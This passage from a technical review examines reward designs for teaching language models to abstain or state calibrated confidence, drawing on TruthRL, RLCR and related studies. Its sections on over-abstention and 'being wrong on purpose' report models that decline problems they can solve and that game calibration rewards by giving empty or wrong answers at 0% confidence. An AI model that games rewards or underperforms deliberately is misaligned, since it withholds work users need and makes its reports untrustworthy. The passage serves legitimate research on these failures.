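The model trained with λ equal to the error cost scores highest in three of the five columns and close to the highest in the other two. When errors cost 10, the model trained without a penalty scores below zero, so never answering would be better. But most of the benefit comes from having any penalty at all. When errors cost 5, training with λ = 1 captures 94% of the best model's gain over the unpenalised one. Setting the penalty too high does more damage. When errors cost 1, the λ = 10 model scores 0.615, while the unpenalised model scores 0.781. On these problems, a designer unsure of the true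 cost would lose little by choosing a moderate penalty. The ordering is the same on the puzzles, but the gaps are wider. The unpenalised model scores 0.837 when errors are free and −2.36 when they cost 20, where the λ = 10 model scores 0.559.

The models can also be run as a cascade, which gives each question to the most cautious model first and moves to the next only when a model abstains. On MATH, the full cascade of five models got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1%. However, the cascade got the other 10.0% wrong, because its last model answers almost everything. Stopping one model earlier gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model on its own. The cascade's main benefit is therefore accuracy close to a majority vote's with about a tenth of the queries.

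### Binary against ternary rewards on factual questions

Puzzles and competition problems test reasoning, but many harmful guesses are about facts. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions for systems that look up documents, and used another language model to judge the answers. Their binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while their ternary reward gave abstentions 0 instead of −1. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

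| Model | Binary: right / wrong / abstained | Ternary: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

The binary reward reduced abstention almost to zero in every case, as expected from the dominance argument. The ternary reward cut errors by at least half, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three rows and 10 in the fourth. Assuming the two models in each row differ only in which questions they decline, the binary model's extra answers were correct 9% to 16% of the time. With λ = 1, an answer needs at least a 50% chance of being correct to be worth giving, so it was better to withhold most of them.

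Although the ternary reward gave lower accuracy than the binary one, it still improved on untrained Llama, which got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong when given documents. The loss of accuracy relative to binary training was larger on questions from other sources. Averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks that were not part of the training, Llama with documents got 52.2% right after binary training and 44.4% after ternary training, while errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

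Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This improved results with the binary reward but made them slightly worse with the ternary one. They suggest that the labels for which questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it learned. The plain ternary reward doesn't have this problem, because it compares an abstention with the answers the model gives at that point in training.

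The result depended heavily on the judge. When a rule-based check replaced the language-model judge, the trained model got essentially nothing right, answered wrongly 3.6% of the time and abstained on the rest. A check that rejects correct answers because of unexpected phrasing lowers the model's apparent accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time but the check accepts only 80% of its correct answers, its answers are marked correct 48% of the time, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

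### How much should an abstention earn?

Wei and colleagues tested three abstention rewards with Llama and concluded that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. They measured this by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which gives wrong and right answers equal weight. The last column repeats the calculation with wrong answers given three times the weight.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
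|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | **3.1** |

An abstention reward of 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 3, and it scores higher than the neutral reward of 0 once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.7. The finding that 0 is best therefore depends on how the researchers scored the models, and wouldn't hold in uses where errors do more harm.

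In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep on multiple-choice medical questions with two small models, Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). Each question had four options plus "I don't know".

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
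| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

They recommend a moderate reward for abstaining, between about −0.25 and 0.3. At −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. The upper end of the recommended range suits Qwen but not Granite, probably because Granite is less accurate. A model that answers every question earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is its overall accuracy. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of the questions and Qwen on 67.5%, which gives averages of −0.06 and 0.35. Once abstaining earns more than a model's average, declining every question scores higher than answering every question, and a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has no better option. Granite's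 abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the reward rose from −0.25 to 0, passing Granite's average of −0.06. The reward never reached Qwen's average of 0.35. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but this jump is far too large for that.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises the neutral reward for setting the threshold at 0.5 however hard the question is. Its alternative reward for abstaining is +1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But the threshold should be fixed when all errors are equally bad, because p already accounts for difficulty. The new reward also keeps the threshold at 0.5. It only increases the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining on either side of the threshold, which may speed up learning but doesn't change what the model should learn.

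### Do penalties merely make models timid?

Abstaining at random would reduce a model's errors and right answers in equal proportion, leaving its accuracy on the questions it answered unchanged. In these experiments that accuracy rose, from 88.6% to 95.8% on MATH and from 60% to 74% for Llama with documents on CRAG. The models also abstained mostly on hard questions. In the puzzle experiments, the penalised models that still answered some puzzles declined 60–95% of the hard ones and roughly 5–15% of the easy ones. On a set of CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them.

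Accuracy on answered questions doesn't show whether a model is too cautious, since a model that answered only the easiest question would have a perfect score. The questions it declined are more informative. Mohamadi and colleagues took the MATH problems that each model declined in at least half its attempts and checked how often the unpenalised model solved them.

| λ | Threshold | Problems declined | Solved by the unpenalised model |
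|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% |

The unpenalised model solved 88.5% of all the problems, so the declined ones were much harder than average. Its success rate on the declined problems is also below the threshold in every row, so declining scored better than letting it answer. Whether the λ = 10 model declines too often depends on how much harm an error does. It declined 878 problems, three quarters of which the unpenalised model solved. That would be far too cautious for a homework helper, but sensible if one error does as much harm as ten right answers do good.

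These averages hide individual mistakes. The λ = 10 model was too cautious on one logic puzzle, declining it 72% of the time although the unpenalised model solved it on every attempt. It was right to decline every attempt at another puzzle, which the unpenalised model solved 87.5% of the time, because the threshold for answering is 91%. Many of the puzzle abstentions may not reflect doubt about an answer. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it could not finish within about 4,000 tokens, and in 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions the model gave time or effort as the reason.

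The objection has more force when the penalty is high for the model's ability. *Honesty Is a Race* reports that its model answered grade-school mathematics problems with 70% accuracy before training, so answering every problem would earn an average reward of zero at a penalty of λ = 2.34. At four times that penalty, both training runs ended with the model declining nearly everything, including problems it had always solved before, but at 1.25 times it kept answering. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains such collapses mathematically. Models in this state are timid, since they withhold answers that are worth giving even under the penalty.

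Teaching abstention by imitation can also make a model abstain too often. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on MATH, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model got 66% right and never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained 39% of the time and made somewhat fewer errors (26% instead of 34%), but it got only 35% right. R-Tuning, a method that trains a model by imitation to decline questions it can't answer, led to even more abstention outside the subject the model was trained on. When Wei and colleagues trained such a model on CRAG, it declined 91% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their ternary model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the untrained model's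 83.0%.

A penalty can also make a model cautious without making it good at choosing which questions to answer. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on short factual questions and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Before training, it answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. The best of four reinforcement learning variants answered 28%, with 22% of its answers wrong. Its average score was 0.009, barely above the 0 it would have scored by never answering. The researchers also left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. That system answered 31%, with 14.5% of its answers wrong, and scored 0.042. The comparison is not quite even, because the judge trained on four times as many questions and the reinforcement learning results varied a lot between runs. Still, the original model already produced more answers worth giving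 than the best retrained model gave.

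## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A ternary reward builds a single confidence threshold into a model, which is why Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. If a model instead states its confidence as a number, users can choose their own thresholds. A nurse might ignore any dose stated with less than 99% confidence, while someone doing a pub quiz might accept an answer at 30%. This only helps if the stated confidence is accurate, and a binary reward does not encourage that accuracy.

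In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for accurate confidence as well as correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the confidence-graded reward from the dosage example, c − (q − c)², where c is correctness and q is the model's stated confidence.

### Why the honest number earns the most

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

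$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and reduces the reward otherwise. An error of 10 percentage points in either direction lowers the reward by 0.01 on average, and an error of 30 points lowers it by 0.09. When q = p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the scheme also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

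A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when one states the true probability. The Brier score is proper. A reward of 1 − |q − c| also seems to measure how close the stated probability q is to the outcome c (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), but it isn't proper. Under this reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.58 on average by saying 70% and 0.7 by saying 100%, so it would earn the most by claiming certainty.

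Squaring p greatly reduces the reward for unlikely guesses. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average under a binary reward and 0.01 under RLCR. That is still more than the 0 an abstention earns if it counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so RLCR encourages the model to guess and state its low confidence rather than abstain.

In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, models were asked who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. A model trained on a binary reward answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but stated 25% confidence and noted that the name was not well known in the field. The lower confidence helps only readers who see it alongside the answer.

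### RLCR against binary training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B models on either HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, or 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They removed one or both of the required paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 HotpotQA training questions, so the model often had to guess. They tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on and on several unfamiliar question sets.

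The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers are right.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
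|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Binary plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Binary plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
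| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The binary-trained model gave a confidence near 100% on almost every question, so its calibration error matched its error rate. However, the researchers obtained its confidence scores by adding a request for them to the end of its response. Some of the gap may exist because the model had not been trained to state its confidence.

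The classifier, a fairer comparison, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence is more reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

Even so, a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar sets is large, and it averages over opposite mistakes. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model answered 91% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA it answered 12% correctly with an error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. Its confidence seems to have moved towards the middle without fully adjusting to the difficulty of each new subject. The higher average accuracy on unfamiliar sets should also be interpreted with care, because nearly all of the gain comes from two sets of mathematics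 problems. On one of them, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 38.6% after binary training on HotpotQA, but only to 45.4% after RLCR.

RLCR's prompt also asks the model to write a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, but most of the benefit comes from the reward. Without the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and responses were less than half as long. Asking the binary-trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement varies by model. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo 2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

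Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences stay concentrated on a few values throughout training, even under rewards that penalize miscalibration. Supervised training beforehand on a wider spread of values improved calibration in all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering accuracy.

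Other work changes what the model attaches its confidence to. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several answers with a confidence for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. When the possible answers form a fixed list with known labels, reinforcement learning may not be needed. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, use a proper scoring rule as the training loss, which has the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers.

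### A confidence reward is an average of error penalties

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with half credit for abstaining, equivalent to λ = 1. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, far worse than RLCR's. That reward only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. The model would need other thresholds to learn to distinguish 60% from 90%.

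Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that the RLCR reward amounts to averaging a threshold-based reward over all thresholds. The model states a confidence q, and the grader then draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If q is at least t, the answer earns 1 − t if right and −t if wrong. Otherwise it counts as an abstention and earns 0. For any single t, this is a rescaled version of the ternary reward. They turned to this approach after training with a different threshold in each prompt had failed.

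The answer counts for every threshold from 0 to q, so a right answer earns on average

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2}$$

Doubling both gives 2q − q² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. Overstating confidence lowers the expected reward because the answer then counts at thresholds where it should have been withheld, and understating it does so because the answer is withheld at thresholds where it was worth giving.

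The thresholds don't have to count equally. Giving some of them more weight produces other scoring rules:

| Weight on threshold t | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 2q − q² | −q² | Brier-type, as in RLCR |
| 1/(1 − t), heavier near 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) | Brier–log hybrid |
| 1/(t(1 − t)), heavier near 0 and 1 | ln(q/ε) | ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) | Logarithmic |

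The logarithmic rule restricts thresholds and confidences to the range from a small number ε to 1 − ε, because its penalties could otherwise grow without limit. Wu and colleagues also divide its rewards by a constant to keep them between −1 and 1.

Averaging the original ternary reward (1, 0 and −λ) evenly over all thresholds gives the hybrid. Rescaling the rewards at a single threshold doesn't change the best behaviour there, but it changes how much that threshold counts in an average. At t = 0.99, λ is 99, so the hybrid gives high thresholds much more influence. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 0.98 under RLCR and 3.62 under the hybrid.

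A designer can make a confidence reward cost-sensitive by choosing the weights. If most users of a medical model will act only on answers with at least 95% confidence, the designer can put most of the weight around t = 0.95. Putting all the weight at t = 0.95 turns the reward back into a ternary one with λ = 19, and the model loses any incentive to distinguish 40% confidence from 60%. A small weight on the other thresholds preserves that incentive.

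### Tests on harder mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult problems. Besides the Brier-type and logarithmic rewards, they tried a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. It uses the critic, PPO's second network, which is trained to minimize the squared error of its reward predictions. With a binary reward, the best prediction is the probability that the response is correct, so the critic's output at the end of a response can serve as a confidence score.

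| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Binary reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| Logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5, prompted for a confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |

The small model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems. The small model had been trained for this task on similar material, while GPT-5 was only prompted. The result shows that training can teach this skill to a weak model, but not that large models would be worse at it with the same training. The comparison between the two confidence rewards is also confounded, because the researchers used PPO for the Brier-type reward and GRPO for the logarithmic one.

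They then tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA, where the Brier-type model got only 5.8% of the questions right. Its calibration error was 0.459, down from 0.821 before training. Wu and colleagues compare this with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but that is also poor calibration. With accuracy that low and an error that large, the Brier-type model's average stated confidence must be about 50%. The rise in its AUROC from 0.561 before training to 0.704 is better evidence of transfer. The critic ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.734, but its calibration error was 0.665, even though its calibration on mathematics had been excellent.

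### Flagging single claims

A long solution can be mostly sound and still contain one doubtful step. Wu and colleagues therefore had the model divide its final solution into claims and give each one a confidence level and a short reason for any doubt. The interface highlights claims whose confidence is below a threshold the user sets. It doesn't delete them, because that would often leave the rest of the solution incoherent.

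Training data rarely include labels for individual claims, so the researchers combined the claim confidences into one number and used the Brier-type reward to score it against whether the final answer was correct. One version multiplies the confidences. This can hide overconfidence, because ten claims stated at 80% give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though each claim sounds fairly safe. Another version uses the lowest confidence, so the model has to give at least one claim a low confidence to express doubt about the answer.

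GPT-5 judged the individual claims on BeyondAIME. Training raised AUROC from 0.617 to 0.741 with the product and to 0.788 with the minimum. It reduced calibration error from 0.456 to 0.311 with the product and to 0.258 with the minimum. For confidence in the whole response, though, the product was better calibrated than the minimum.

Using the minimum also biases the scores. If a solution contains two independent steps that are each 80% likely to be right, it has a 64% chance of succeeding. The reward then encourages the model to assign 64% to one step, although 80% would be accurate, and doesn't depend on the other step's score as long as it stays above 64%. The scores are probably more useful for finding the weakest step than as a probability for every claim.

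The critic produces a value at every token, but it did not help here. Its value dropped when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. The critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is right.

### Being wrong on purpose

The RLCR reward needs its first term, c, even if the designer only wants to improve calibration. Without it, an answer with honestly stated confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless the outcome is certain. A model could then earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

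Damani and colleagues observed exactly this. They took a binary-trained model and continued training it on the calibration term alone. It ended up writing empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. (Applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, and not to the answer, prevented the collapse.)

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can also happen when the reward includes correctness. Suppose a designer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier term, making the reward c − 2(q − c)². Stating q = p is still optimal, and the average reward is then

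$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

If the Brier term has a weight of 2, a model that tries to answer and reports its true chance p of being right has a negative expected reward whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.3, it loses 0.12 on average, whereas it would lose nothing by writing gibberish with 0% confidence. With a weight of k, giving up in this way is better than trying whenever p is below (k − 1)/k. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that never makes giving up the better choice, because the cut-off there is zero.

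The doubled term can be seen as adding an abstention threshold of 50%, and in some of Tan and colleagues' runs the model did reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A designer might want such a threshold but would not have chosen this one deliberately, and the model can satisfy it with any wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. A model that stops attempting problems it solves 30% of the time also loses the chance to get better at them.

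### Conditions for resisting the hack

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme resists the hack if it meets three conditions:

1. At q = p, a small change in confidence brings no gain on average, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.
2. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
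3. At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two make honesty optimal. An honest model then earns V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. Differentiating this gives

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

because the remaining terms are the ones that condition 1 sets to zero. A better chance of being right therefore never reduces the reward as long as f is at least as large as g. Since f never falls and g never rises, it is enough to check the lowest confidence.

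If V fell anywhere as the chance of being right rose, a model could earn more reward by deliberately giving worse answers. Suppose truthfully stating 30% confidence earned more on average than truthfully stating 60%. A model with a 60% chance of being right could then answer properly half the time, write nonsense the other half, and truthfully state 30% confidence every time.

RLCR only just meets the third condition, since right and wrong answers both receive 0 at zero confidence. The doubled version fails it, because at zero confidence a right answer receives −1 and a wrong one 0. The doubled version is twice the RLCR reward, with 1 subtracted for every right answer.

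Tan and colleagues also prove that the safe schemes are exactly the weighted averages of error penalties described above, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. The binary reward is the special case with no weight on any threshold and constants of 1 and 0. It meets the conditions only weakly, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

A logarithmic score added to a correctness reward of 1 fails the third condition because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Giving up then earns more on average than honest effort whenever p is below about 0.65. The score becomes safe if the designer gives it a small enough weight and sets a minimum confidence, as Wu and colleagues did.

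### When models give up in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each scheme on four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 75.5 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier term alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
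| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | 75.2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 69.8 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| RLCR | 74.8 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 74.6 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

The unsafe schemes reduced accuracy most where the model was least likely to be right. On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath, the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Testing only on BigMath or the original HotpotQA would have revealed little of this harm.

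The theory doesn't fully predict when this will happen. Binary training solved 32.3% of the hard BigMath problems, well below the 50% cut-off, yet training with the doubled Brier term still solved 31.9%. The average may combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it almost never does, and giving up on the second kind barely changes the reward or the accuracy.

Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with the logarithmic score. In one test, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time and had an accuracy of zero, while RLCR reached 34.4%. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA with the same score kept an accuracy of 59.5%. An unsafe reward may therefore work for one model and dataset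 and fail for another, which is a good reason to use a safe one from the start.

### Choosing which way to err

Safe schemes differ in how they penalize a model for misjudging its chance of being right. RLCR gives equal penalties for overstating and understating confidence by the same amount, while the hybrid penalizes overstatement more. Under the hybrid, if a model has an 80% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence lowers its average reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. A model that is unsure of its chances therefore does better by erring on the low side.

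Tan and colleagues arrange the safe schemes in order, from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence:

1. the binary reward, which costs an overconfident model nothing;
2. a family of rewards that put more weight on low thresholds;
3. RLCR, which weights all thresholds equally;
4. a family that puts more weight on high thresholds;
5. the Brier–log hybrid.

They trained models with eight schemes from this range and compared average confidence with accuracy. Overconfidence generally decreased along the list for three models from different families or generations. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. The order describes relative tendencies, so a reward near the cautious end doesn't necessarily produce an underconfident model. On BigMath, the models trained with RLCR and the hybrid were both well calibrated.

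The cautious end looks attractive for questions about doses, where a confident error does far more harm than an unnecessary check. But a model may not learn equally well from every reward that resists hacking. The hybrid meets all three conditions, yet its accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, compared with 51.1% for RLCR.

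## How the training algorithm transmits or loses a penalty

A reward that makes honesty optimal in theory may still fail to teach it, because training uses advantages rather than the rewards themselves. GRPO calculates each advantage by comparing a response's reward with those of the rest of its group, and that comparison can remove the error penalty entirely.

### Groups in which every response is an answer

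Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, gets it right six times and wrong twice, and never abstains. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −λ, so the mean reward is (6 − 2λ)/8. Each right answer lies (1 + λ)/4 above the mean and each wrong one 3(1 + λ)/4 below it. The standard deviation is √3(1 + λ)/4, and dividing by it cancels 1 + λ:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{3} \approx -1.73$$

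These values are the same at λ = 0, λ = 1 and λ = 99, so for this group the harshest penalty has the same effect on training as a binary reward.

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages are then (1 + λ)/4 and −3(1 + λ)/4, so raising λ makes the update larger but doesn't change its direction. The larger size may have little effect, because AdamW, the optimiser in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiments, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any factor common to all groups. With rewards of 1 − t and −t, raising t doesn't change the update at all. As Terven and colleagues point out, it lowers every answer's reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the change.

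### What one abstention changes

Now suppose the eight responses are five right answers, two wrong ones and an abstention. The mean is (5 − 2λ)/8 and the abstention earns 0, so before any division its advantage is

$$0 - \frac{5 - 2\lambda}{8} = \frac{2\lambda - 5}{8}$$

This is positive when λ is above 5/2. At that value the threshold t is 5/7, which equals the model's accuracy on the seven attempts it answered. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when the group's accuracy on answered attempts is below t, and less likely when it is above. The same holds for any group with R right answers, W wrong ones and at least one abstention, because λ > R/W is equivalent to R/(R + W) < t.

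In effect, GRPO applies Chow's rule with the group's accuracy as its estimate of p. With seven answers, the estimate is rough. A model that is right 80% of the time should answer when λ is 5/2, but about 15% of groups of seven will contain four or fewer right answers and push it towards abstaining.

The table shows the advantages for this group after division by the standard deviation.

| λ | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
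|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0 | −1.69 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.38 | −1.73 |
| 99 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

Above λ = 1, raising the penalty mainly raises the advantage of abstaining, until it nearly equals that of a right answer. The advantage of a wrong answer hardly changes. At λ = 99, the advantages of abstaining and of a right answer differ by only 0.02, so this group gives the model almost no incentive to solve the problem rather than abstain.

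When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the wrong-answer penalty λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a group has just two of these outcomes, normalisation keeps the order of their rewards but removes the size of the gap. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. In a group of right answers and abstentions, λ has no effect because no answer is penalised.

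Wei and colleagues tracked two kinds of group while training TruthRL. "Pro-abstention" groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, while "anti-abstention" groups contain an abstention and at least one right answer. Under the ternary reward, the share of abstentions rose steadily in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups. Their binary reward gives −1 to everything in a pro-abstention group, so those groups have no effect on training, but the anti-abstention groups still discourage abstaining. This is why abstention almost disappeared from the binary-trained models.

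The label "anti-abstention" is too broad, however. With TruthRL's penalty of λ = 1, a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention has a mean reward of −0.25, which gives the abstention a positive advantage. As the penalty rises, abstentions have a positive advantage in more of the groups that contain right answers.

### Abstentions the model never samples

None of this helps if the model never abstains during training. Granite's abstention rate on MATH was only 0.03% before reinforcement learning, and Jha and colleagues found that it was zero afterward. At the initial rate, with eight responses per problem, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, or roughly 20 groups in a pass through 8,000 training problems.

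Jha and colleagues attribute the zero abstention rate to insufficient exploration, but their choice of reward probably contributed. Abstaining earned −0.25, so it had a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of a correct answer was below 37.5%. Granite was already solving 46% of the problems, so on a typical problem the rare abstention would have had a negative advantage.

Besides imitation training on random "I don't know" labels, they tried a supervised warm-up that followed R-Tuning and relabelled only the questions that the model had got wrong. After this warm-up, the abstention reward had a strong effect on MATH:

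| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 25% | 69% | 5% |
| −0.8 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 34% | 44% |
| −0.25 | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 96% |

But the warm-up seems to have made the model worse at mathematics. In the first row, it got only 25% of problems right, compared with 46% before any training and 66% after reinforcement learning without a warm-up. Abstention can't explain the drop, because the model answered nearly every problem. The method also worked differently on medical questions, where the model abstained only 4–8% of the time at every reward tested from −0.5 to 0.1.

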